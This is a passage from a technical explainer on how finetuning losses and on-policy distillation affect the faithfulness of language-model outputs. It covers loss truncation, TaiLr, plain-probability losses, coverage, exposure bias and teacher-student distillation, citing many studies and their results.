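| NLL, searching for the likeliest headline | 3.51 |
| NLL, sampling from the likeliest words only (top-p) | 3.42 |
| NLL, ordinary sampling | 2.96 |

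The standard errors are 0.05 or 0.06, so the truncated model's lead is probably real. But its headlines also went through an extra step, in which the software sampled many headlines and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Kang and Hashimoto did not try this step with the NLL model, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from truncation. With ordinary sampling for both models, truncation raised a human-judged quality score from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88. With the extra step, the truncated model's diversity score fell to 0.12.

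### High loss as a sign of a bad reference

Loss truncation depends on bad references having higher losses than good ones. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, tested this on five datasets for summarizing or simplifying text. They finetuned BART, a small pretrained model, and counted an output as hallucinated if it contained a name, date, number or (for the medical datasets) medical condition that was missing from the source. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated outputs:

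| Dataset | NLL | Loss truncation | Truncation by loss on names and numbers | Unsupported sentences removed from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 |
| XSum (BBC news) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 |

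Truncation reduced hallucination on every dataset, but only slightly on XSum. Before finetuning, the losses on good and bad references hardly differed. After one pass through the data, bad references had higher losses on average (0.049 versus 0.043 on XSum), but the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them.

One reason is that most of the words in a bad reference are ordinary. Many Cochrane summaries include the boilerplate "The evidence is current to", followed by a date that often isn't in the source. A model soon predicts nearly all of this sentence easily and learns to write it with a wrong date. Flores and Cohan therefore tried ranking examples by the loss on names, dates and numbers alone. This halved the Cochrane rate again, but ROUGE overlap with the references also fell from 37.6 to 21.8, so the summaries may have become less useful.

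On XSum, the unsupported names and numbers had a lower average loss than the supported ones (0.95 against 1.35), whereas the method needs them to have a higher loss. The BART model in this study had already been finetuned on XSum, so it may have learned many of the unsupported details before the experiment began.

Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, started from models without that earlier finetuning and saw a more helpful pattern. On XSum, the models learned supported words early and with high confidence, and unsupported ones later and with less confidence. One reference took the word "package" from an article about a security alert and added the unsupported word "Party". The probability of "package" rose early in training and that of "Party" only later. Factual errors in the outputs also increased as training went on. Goyal and colleagues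 trained normally for a while and then ignored the tokens with the highest losses. They report that this substantially improved factuality on XSum without making the summaries copy more from the article. The loss therefore helps identify unsupported words only after the model has learned the task and before it has learned the noise.

Checking references directly against their sources, when possible, may work better than using the loss to guess which ones are bad. Removing unsupported sentences from the CNN and *Daily Mail* references cut hallucination from 68.1% to 32.0%, compared with 58.8% for loss truncation. The comparison somewhat favours removal, because Flores and Cohan used the same check to clean the references and to score the outputs.

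### Reducing the weight of single tokens

Dropping a whole headline because of the word "Thursday" wastes the rest of it. Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, developed a loss called TaiLr that works on tokens. They began by comparing how strongly forward KL and total variation push the model toward a sampled reference y:

$$\nabla \text{KL} \approx -\frac{1}{q(y)}\nabla q(y) \qquad\qquad \nabla \text{TV} \approx \begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{p(y)}\nabla q(y) & \text{if } q(y) < p(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

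If a reference has a true share of 0.1 and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, KL multiplies the gradient of that probability by 1,000, while total variation multiplies it by 10. Total variation stops raising the model's probability once it reaches the true share.

There are two obstacles to using total variation as a loss. It applies to whole texts, while training works token by token, and p is unknown. For the first, Ji and colleagues proved that the total variation between whole texts is at most the expected sum of the total variations at each token. For the second, they replaced p with a mixture that gives weight γ to the reference token and 1 − γ to the model's own distribution. The result is NLL with a weight on each token:

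$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TaiLr}} = -\left(\frac{q}{\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,q}\right)\log q$$

Here q is the probability of the reference token, and training treats the weight in brackets as a constant. When γ is 0, the weight is 1 and the loss is ordinary NLL. When γ is 1, the weight is q and the gradient equals that of 1 − q, often called the plain-probability loss.

The headline about the Mill Lane bridge shows the difference. The numbers below are the sizes of the push on the reference token's logit:

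| Reference token | Probability | NLL | TaiLr with γ = 0.1 | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May" (correct) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "Bridge" (one of several good openings) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| "June" (wrong month) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The wrong month has over nine times as much influence as the right one with NLL, but only about half as much with the plain-probability loss. However, the plain-probability loss would also reduce the influence of a correct drug name if the model gave it a low probability.

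In their cleanest experiment, Ji and colleagues trained a small network on image captions and treated its distribution as the truth, so they could calculate the true probability of any caption. They then trained two new networks on 10,000 captions generated by the first, one with NLL and one with TaiLr. On new reference captions, the NLL model had a perplexity of 22.6 and the TaiLr model 22.4. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.) The researchers also scored the two models' own captions under the true distribution, where the perplexity was 31.6 for NLL and 26.9 for TaiLr. So the NLL model wrote less plausible captions, even though its loss on new reference captions was almost the same as the TaiLr model's.

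On real data, TaiLr raised ROUGE-L on Gigaword from 35.7 to 36.2 and a translation score from 34.3 to 35.1. These gains are small, and neither test measured faithfulness. The best γ ranged from about 0.1 for translation to about 0.00001 for stories. Loss truncation did badly on stories because total loss grows with length, so it discarded the long ones.

### The family from NLL to plain probability

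Recent work on reasoning models has revived the plain-probability loss. Li and colleagues place it in a family with NLL, where p now stands for the model's probability for the reference token:

$$f_a(p) = \frac{1-p^a}{a}, \qquad \text{push on the reference token's logit} = p^a(1-p)$$

As a approaches 0, the loss becomes NLL, and at a = 1 it is 1 − p. The gradient with respect to the token's logit is largest in magnitude at p = a/(1 + a), which is 0 for NLL, 0.5 for a = 1 and about 0.91 for a = 10. A larger a therefore gives more influence to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

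Raising a also changes what the model would learn with unlimited data. NLL is lowest when the model copies the references' distribution. For a between 0 and 1, the lowest expected loss comes from raising each token's true share to the power 1/(1 − a) and rescaling, which makes common choices more common. At a = 1, the best strategy is to always pick the most common token. The effect on unsupported content depends on whether it is in the minority:

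| Share of references with the unsupported token | NLL | a = 0.5 | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 100% |

The second row applies to the drummers' biographies, where 60 of 100 references added a band that the input table didn't list. An ideal model trained with the plain-probability loss would add a band every time. Such losses can therefore suppress occasional errors in the references but would amplify systematic ones. Most references in WikiBio and XSum contain additions, although any particular addition may still be rare.

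The accuracy figures behind Li and colleagues' comparison of the two losses show how much the task matters:

| Task | Model | NLL | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medical reasoning, ten benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Keyboard-lettering puzzles, exact answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 |

In mathematics, ordinary NLL did even better than plain probability (38.16) once the researchers excluded every token with a probability below 0.2. This supports their view that the unlikely tokens caused the harm. In the puzzles, the unlikely tokens were the ones the model needed to learn from, and the model trained with plain probability learned nothing.

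Which loss works better also depends on the length of the references. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the two losses on worked solutions averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. Plain probability did better on the short ones but much worse on the longest, which contain many changes of direction ("wait", "alternatively"). Two of the models trained on the longest solutions with plain probability wrote over 20,000 tokens on average, compared with about 14,000 and 13,000 for NLL. Yu and colleagues suggest that these models hadn't properly learned hard steps such as when to stop.

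All these tests measure whether an answer is correct, not whether a text is faithful to a source, and bad references can affect the two very differently. Yu and colleagues also trained models only on solutions with wrong final answers. On mathematics benchmarks, those models reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct solutions, presumably because a model can still learn how to reason from a failed attempt. A summary with an invented date has no similar benefit. The direct evidence on faithfulness still comes mainly from the older work on truncation, where gains range from large to negligible.

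### Two reasons for a low probability

*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) observes that an unlikely reference token may be something the model has yet to learn, or it may be wrong. Some methods ignore this distinction. ProFit, for example, skips every token below a chosen probability.

Others use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called DEFT that adjusts *a* at each position. Where the model spreads its probability widely, *a* is close to 0 and the loss resembles NLL. Where the model is confident, *a* moves toward 1, so a reference that contradicts the prediction has little influence. DEFT measures confidence by how concentrated the distribution is, which it calculates from the sum of the squared probabilities. In the bridge example, that sum is about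 0.81 when the model predicts the month and 0.29 when it predicts the first word. DEFT would therefore weaken the update toward "June" but leave the one toward "Bridge" nearly at full strength.

DEFT beat NLL in almost all the domains tested, but the tests again measured task performance rather than faithfulness. I expect an entropy rule to improve faithfulness when references contradict the source, since a model that reads the source well will confidently predict the right word. It should help much less when references add facts. If a reference names a band that the table doesn't list, the model is uncertain about the name because the source doesn't determine it. An entropy rule would treat this uncertainty as a gap in the model's knowledge and train on the name almost as strongly as NLL does.

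Xie and colleagues analyse the same losses through the distribution that each one moves the model toward. With a weight w on the reference token, the target is

$$Q = w \cdot (\text{all probability on the reference token}) + (1-w)\cdot(\text{the model's current distribution})$$

NLL is the case w = 1. For the mistaken "June", the plain-probability loss has w = 0.05, so the target gives "June" a probability of about 0.10 and "May" 0.86. The update is much weaker but still in the wrong direction. The model never learns a better alternative from a lower weight, because the rest of the target is the model's own distribution.

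Xie and colleagues therefore replace that part with a blend of the model's distribution and a teacher model's. Their method did best in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset they tested. In summarization, a teacher given the source could in principle raise the probability of "May" when the reference has "June". They did not test this, and a teacher that makes things up would pass on its errors.

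### The case for coverage

Suppose that U in the worked example is correct but unusual, such as a second valid proof or a summary that mentions a rare side effect. The numbers stay the same, but model 1's lower NLL now makes more sense. In 16 attempts, model 1 has an 81% chance of producing U at least once, and model 2 has a chance of about 0.016%. If a reliable checker can pick the best of the 16, model 1's nonsense does little harm, but the checker can't pick U from model 2's attempts if none of them contains it.

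Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

$$\text{Cov}_N(p \,\|\, q) = \Pr_{y \sim p}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the share of references that the model produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. For N = 16, it is 0 for model 1 and 0.1 for model 2. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a system draws N responses and keeps the best one. They also prove that maximum-likelihood training can achieve good coverage with less data than it needs for a low KL divergence. This is a strong argument for using maximum-likelihood training before reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce good responses that the model sometimes produces.

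Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) found in *PriFT* that when the token weights in the plain-probability loss come from the model being trained, each update changes the next weight. Tokens the model already favours become nearly certain, and the probabilities of the least favoured fall toward zero. Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the original model instead raised the share of mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.76 percentage points. After later reinforcement learning, models trained this way also did better than those trained with the other SFT methods compared.

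The value of coverage depends on having a way to reject bad outputs, such as checking the answer to a mathematics problem. A patient reading a summary of their hospital stay usually sees only one output, which nothing has reliably checked. For such summaries, losing a little variety may be worthwhile if it means fewer invented doses.

NLL doesn't guarantee coverage either. If a correct kind of answer occurs once in 1,000 references and the dataset has 500, there is a 61% chance that it never appears, and then the loss doesn't directly penalize the model for giving it low probability. In a graph-reasoning experiment by Chen and colleagues, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving. Long finetuning can also make outputs too uniform. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) cites a comparison of hundreds of models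 in which continuing SFT beyond two passes through the data worsened the results of later reinforcement learning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same loss of variety under standard SFT. Its remedy is to train the model partly on its own softened predictions, which improved results before and after reinforcement learning.

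## Training on reference text and generating from the model's own text

With teacher forcing, the model continues the reference text during training, but in use it continues its own text, which may contain errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias because training exposes the model only to correct preceding words. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that this makes models rely too heavily on the preceding words.

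One system in the BBC study called Zac Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". Goldsmith was a Conservative, and the best-known leader of UKIP, a rival party, was Nigel Farage. Nobody recorded the model's probabilities, but the word order suggests a possible explanation. After "UKIP leader", the most likely next word in British news was "Nigel", regardless of the article being summarized. References for articles about Conservative candidates rarely begin that way, so the model had little practice continuing accurately from such an opening. The loss on held-out references can't reveal this weakness because it also covers only predictions that follow correct words.

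An early remedy was to feed the model some of its own predictions during training while keeping the reference as the target. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) points out that once the model's text departs from the reference, the reference no longer shows how to continue. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk", the next target is still the reference's fifth word, so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

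### From one error to many

A simple calculation makes long outputs look hopeless. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 tokens is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

and in 500 tokens it is over 99%. This has nothing to do with exposure bias as such, since it assumes that earlier errors don't affect later ones. It also assumes that every token is equally risky, when most words in a summary can't misstate the source. If only 5 of the 100 tokens carry facts, and each of those has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error drops to 5%.

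The share of texts with errors also depends on whether errors are independent. If they come in runs of five, an average error rate of 1% means that a run starts at only 0.2% of tokens. About 18% of 100-token texts then contain an error, compared with 63% if errors are independent, but the affected texts contain more errors on average.

Errors do seem to cluster. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly. The models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. When asked about their mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. So many of the later errors came from staying consistent with the first one, not from a lack of knowledge.

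*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked individual claims in long factual answers. In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor that rose with model size from 1.08 to 1.71. Larger models were still less likely to make an unsupported claim in both cases. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. These figures imply a fall from about 80% to 50% after an unsupported claim.

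Unsupported claims also became more common toward the end of an answer. The last column of this table follows from the other two:

| Model | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

The largest model was far more accurate than the smallest at both the start and the end of an answer. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but this is true only of the relative rise in errors from start to end.

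Some of the clustering probably comes from topics that a model knows little about, where every claim is more likely to be wrong. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti used a stronger model's probabilities during generation to suppress tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The method kept the average disagreement between the models fixed, so the stronger model's knowledge alone is less likely to explain the improvement, though it still might. These answers came from memory, however, and a model with a document in its input may recover from mistakes more often because it can return to the document.

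### How errors can grow with length

A reader of a summary sees a wrong date whatever comes after it, so in that sense the model can't recover. But the amount of further damage depends on whether the rest of the text goes wrong too. Here is the expected number of wrong tokens if the chance of a first error is 0.1% at each token:

| Length in tokens | Errors don't affect later tokens | Every token after the first error is wrong |
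|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

In the last column, doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong tokens. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this in 2010 for imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The simplest method, behavior cloning, fits the program to a record of the expert's choices, and SFT is behavior cloning for text. Suppose the program departs from the expert's choices in a fraction ε of the situations the expert reached, and each of H steps can add a penalty of up to one unit. The total penalty can then be of order εH². The theorem makes no assumption about recovery, so its bound covers the worst case, in which the program never recovers from a mistake.

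Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later proposed DAgger, in which the program acts, the expert labels each situation the program reaches with the right choice, and the program trains on those labels. The total loss then grows only in proportion to H, provided that the expert could recover from any single wrong step while adding only a small, fixed loss. If one wrong step can ruin everything that follows, DAgger's guarantee is no better than behavior cloning's.

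For a long time this was the standard theoretical case against training only on references. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the problem came from the loss that the earlier analysis used, which counts wrong choices step by step. Log loss is different because the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. Minimizing it therefore fits the distribution of whole texts, including the way each token depends on the earlier ones. With high probability, the result satisfies

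$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, π* is the process that wrote the references, π̂ is the trained model, n is the number of references, |Π| is the number of models training could choose from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The Hellinger distance, D_H, measures how far apart two distributions over whole texts are. Text length doesn't appear in the formula. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D_H below the references' average.

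That score could be faithfulness, with 1 for a faithful text and 0 for any other. If the references are 95% faithful and D_H is 0.05, the model will be faithful at least 90% of the time, however long its outputs are. This is a strong guarantee, but it needs several assumptions:

- Some model in the class matches the process that wrote the references exactly.
- Training finds the model in the class with the highest likelihood.
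- The references are independent samples, and new sources are of the same kind as the training sources.
- The class doesn't become more complex as texts get longer, which is reasonable for a transformer because it uses the same weights at every position.
- The whole text gets a single bounded score.

If each token adds to the score instead, a model can lose more of it on a longer text. The number of references needed then grows in proportion to the length if the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, as writers' choices do, the number can still grow with the square of the length.

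The first assumption is the most doubtful, since a small model may be unable to match a much larger one, let alone a population of human writers. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped it in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that the error again grows with text length. Suppose the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 from the references. In bad cases, minimizing log loss can yield a model whose squared distance is of order 0.01 for texts of 100 tokens and 0.1 for texts of 1,000, even with unlimited data.

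Changing the loss helps only up to a point. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any objective that sums losses on single tokens has cases where the error grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. This includes the objectives used in online imitation, where the learner trains on its own attempts. There is a method that avoids this growth, but it requires solving an optimization problem that is impractical for large models. Even for a much simpler family of models, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better, given a standard assumption from cryptography. These are worst-case results, so we can't use them to estimate how large the error is for a particular language model.

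### When training on the model's own text helps

Even if collecting the learner's own attempts doesn't remove the dependence on length, it often works better than SFT. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue that this is mainly because the student cannot represent its teacher, rather than because errors accumulate.

They first tested the case where the student can represent the teacher. They improved a base model with reinforcement learning and used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model, so weights that would let the student match the teacher certainly existed. On arithmetic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems, SFT on the teacher's answers matched the teacher's performance. Training on the student's own answers was no better and no faster. When the references came from a source the student couldn't match,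 such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, SFT fell well short.

Their first theorem treats the whole response as one step, so errors can't accumulate. It assumes that the teacher and the best possible student would always succeed, but that the student can't reproduce the teacher's usual answer. For instance, the teacher may nearly always give a short proof that is beyond the student, and only once in 1,000 responses give a longer one that the student could learn. In the worst case, any method that uses only the teacher's responses then needs about 1,000 times as many of them. If the teacher instead scores the student's own attempts, the longer proof can come up much sooner, as long as the student already writes it occasionally.

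Their second theorem gives a condition under which this works. It splits the teacher's score for a response into a part proportional to real quality and a remainder, such as a preference for short responses. The condition is that the remainder must not favour a bad student among those that score nearly as well as possible. A bad preference in the teacher's score does no harm if no student of this size can act on it. Zhang and colleagues illustrated the condition by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. Average accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher and only to 27.1% with the other.

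Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove a related benefit. A learner that can query the expert during its own attempts only needs to be able to represent how good each choice is, not the expert's full pattern of choices. A learner that sees only recorded demonstrations can't get this benefit without stronger assumptions. In their experiments with small networks on standard control tasks, the advantage grew as the learner became smaller than the expert, but language models may behave differently.

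### Hallucination in translation

Machine translation provides the most direct evidence that exposure bias makes outputs unfaithful. Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English systems on medical texts and tested them on other subjects, including law, film subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", which sounds like an instruction from a medicine leaflet.

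To reduce exposure bias, they continued training with a method called minimum risk training. The model generates four translations of each source sentence, and training favours those that best match the reference as a whole. The table gives the percentage of hallucinations on the unfamiliar subjects. Beam width is the number of partial translations the software keeps while searching for the most likely one, and label smoothing assigns a little of the target probability to tokens other than the reference token.

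| Training | Beam width 1 | Beam width 4 | Beam width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 28 | 35 | 37 |
| NLL, then minimum risk | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| NLL with label smoothing | 27 | 33 | 39 |
| NLL with label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24 | 26 | 32 |

Only 1% to 2% of translations of medical texts were hallucinations, so unfamiliar input was the main cause of hallucination and exposure bias made the problem worse. This fits the theory, since the log-loss guarantee covers only sources like those in training.

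To find the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that the NLL model gave to each token of a correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation's tokens were clearly more probable only in the first few positions. After that, the two sentences' tokens were about equally probable, because the model was predicting mainly from the preceding English words. A hallucination that is still a candidate after the first few tokens is therefore penalized very little later, and a wider search makes it more likely to remain a candidate that long. After minimum risk training, the gap in probability was wider at later positions.

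This is good evidence that exposure bias contributes, but most of the hallucinations remained. Minimum risk training also replaces the token loss with a score for the whole translation, so the change in objective could explain part of the improvement. The annotators counted translations that were unrelated to the source, which is a much more severe failure than one invented date in an otherwise accurate summary.

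### On-policy distillation

Minimum risk training gives the model one score for a whole output. On-policy distillation gives a score for every token, which it gets from a second, usually stronger, model. Researchers call the model in training the student and the other the teacher. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, worked out a general form of the method, and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a simple version:

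1. Give the student a prompt, including any source, and let it generate a response.
2. Run the teacher once over the same prompt and response, and record the probability it gives to each token that the student chose.
3. Score each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. Update the student to make tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely. Then generate new responses with the updated student.

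Suppose the student is generating the headline about Mill Lane bridge. After "Bridge closes in", it gives "May" a probability of 0.70 and "June" 0.20, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.01. If the student samples "June", the score is ln(0.01/0.20), or −3.0. If it samples "May", the score is +0.31. Averaged over the student's own samples, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so training the student to raise its score lowers that divergence. Unlike a fixed reference, the teacher can score any text the student generates.

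The teacher's scores tend to drop where an error begins. Thinking Machines Lab gave a student model a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as ordinary arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's scores penalized the words that led the student into the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. Similarly, in a summary, the first appearance of a wrong name would get a low score, while later repetitions might not be penalized. This is reasonable if fixing the first appearance prevents the rest, but it gives the student little practice in correcting a mistake it has already made.

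The method is cheap because the teacher only has to read the response, not write one. *On-Policy Distillation* quotes these results from the Qwen3 team for a competition mathematics test, AIME 2024:

| Training | Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's responses | 55.0 | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

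Thinking Machines Lab found something similar with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. SFT on 400,000 prompts brought its score to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the SFT trend, the lab estimates that SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe on-policy distillation as increasingly common in training reasoning models.

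In their original experiments, Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on summarization, starting with small models already finetuned on XSum and using a larger finetuned model as the teacher. Averaged over three student sizes, on-policy distillation raised ROUGE scores 2.1 times as much as earlier kinds of distillation did. These scores measure overlap with the BBC's own summaries, which is a poor guide to faithfulness.

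A student model can also train on its own text without a teacher. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, had a model solve mathematics problems, kept only the solutions that were correct and short, and trained the model on those with ordinary NLL. Average length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. So NLL can be used for on-policy training, but this requires a reliable way to pick good outputs, which is harder to find for summaries than for mathematics.

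### When the student gets worse

Training on the student's text assumes that the teacher gives useful guidance there, but if that text is bad enough, it is unlike the text the teacher was trained on. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 students mainly on hard mathematics problems, choosing those the student solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the divergence between student and teacher kept falling. Their explanation is that after a wrong step, the teacher predicts how the wrong solution would continue, and the student learns to continue it.

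The size of the damage is very uncertain. The main test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 percentage points. The untrained student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0% in three evaluations. Yang and colleagues rely instead on all eight changes being negative. This would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the configurations were independent, but they aren't fully independent because they involve closely related models and tests. The same software improved a smaller student on easier problems, from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a programming error is unlikely. But the student, the benchmark and the share of problems the student failed all differed in that comparison, and any of these could explain the different result.

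*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) examines one such failure in detail. Two 1.5-billion-parameter students learned from the same teacher, JustRL. The student with earlier training in long reasoning improved. The other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, lost much of its accuracy within 100 steps, even though its training loss fell.

Training with the teacher made the weaker student less likely to answer too early. At a fixed set of points where the student could either answer or keep reasoning, its probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.07, well below the teacher's 0.30. But the student had never learned to reason at length, and by then only 8% of its continuations reached an answer. The teacher's continuations from the same points were right 60% of the time. As training went on, the student's responses became less coherent and the teacher's predictions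 on them less certain, and the student learned to match those uncertain predictions.

Ordinary SFT prepared weak students well for on-policy distillation. Hong and colleagues first trained the students on the teacher's own solutions, then switched to on-policy distillation. With enough SFT beforehand, switching gave substantially better results on competition problems than continuing with SFT. The initial SFT sometimes did little for accuracy by itself, so its main value was to make the student's text good enough for the teacher to correct.

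The choice of teacher also matters, and a stronger model can be a worse teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares four teachers for a small Qwen3 base model and finds that the one that performed best on the task helped the student least. A teacher helped if its scores separated the student's correct responses from its incorrect ones. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher JustRL gave higher scores to responses that were correct and short, and its student gained 16.2 points. A Qwen3-4B teacher gave higher scores to overlong, repetitive responses, and its student learned to produce them.

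### Inheriting the teacher's faults

On-policy distillation can correct the mismatch between reference text and the model's own text, but its target is still another model's distribution. If the teacher adds an unsupported cause, such as flood damage, to 5% of its headlines, a student that matches it perfectly will do so at the same rate. When the student makes an addition that the teacher would also make, the score for those words is close to zero, so the update barely changes their probability. Even the leading models often fail FACTS Grounding, so choosing the strongest available teacher doesn't avoid the problem.

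Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a student with low divergence must produce text to which the teacher assigns high probability. This guarantees only that the student follows the teacher's preferences, which may be bad. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the student learned exactly the bad preferences in the teacher's scores.

What passes from teacher to student isn't a simple copy of what the teacher knows. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated facts from skills with an artificial task. The facts were random tables of digits that a model could only memorize, and the skill was combining several lookups in the right order. Some teachers knew extra tables, others had the extra skill, and a control teacher had neither:

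| What the teacher could add | Student's accuracy | With the control teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Skill, tested on new patterns of steps | 79.10% | 0.72% |
| Facts, tested by single lookups | 13.12% | 0.03% |

The direction of the KL divergence explains most of the gap. A fact to which the student assigns almost no probability hardly affects the reverse KL. Switching to forward KL restored much of the transfer of facts. On real tests, distillation with reverse KL raised mathematics scores by 6.47 percentage points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

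This could be an advantage for writing based on a source, because the source supplies the facts and the student only needs to learn from the teacher how to use them. But Tang and Yang didn't test that kind of writing, and a student could also pick up bad habits. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students learned overconfidence from teachers trained with reinforcement learning. The students then gave fluent but false answers to some questions that they lacked the facts for but had previously answered correctly.

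Training only on examples that the teacher gets right is not enough either. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compares training on problems that two teachers both solved with training on problems that both failed. The better teacher helped the student about equally with either set, and slightly more with the problems it had failed. So, at least in mathematics, the student learns a way of working more than particular answers. If the same holds for summaries, removing the documents that a teacher summarizes badly would do little to stop the student from learning the teacher's habit of adding details.

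A more useful precaution would be to have people label the unsupported claims in some of the student's summaries, then check whether the teacher scores those claims lower than supported ones. If it doesn't, we can't expect distillation to remove them. To reduce hallucination in summaries, Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the student using a judgment separate from the teacher's.

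## References that state facts the model does not know

Many finetuning examples include no source text, so the model must answer from what it learned in pretraining. Training on a true, well-written reference in these examples can still make the model less truthful if the reference states a fact the model never learned. In this section, "hallucination" means a false statement about the world.

In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman set out the best-known argument that finetuning a model on facts it does not know teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. The Decoder gives an example in which the finetuning data asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The reference is "Solo", but the film is missing from the pretraining data. Training still raises the probability of "Solo" and lowers the probability of everything else the model might have written, including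 "I don't know". Learning this title does not help with the next question, because the right answers to thousands of such questions have little in common. But the references all give a specific answer with no expression of doubt, and the model can carry that pattern over to new questions.

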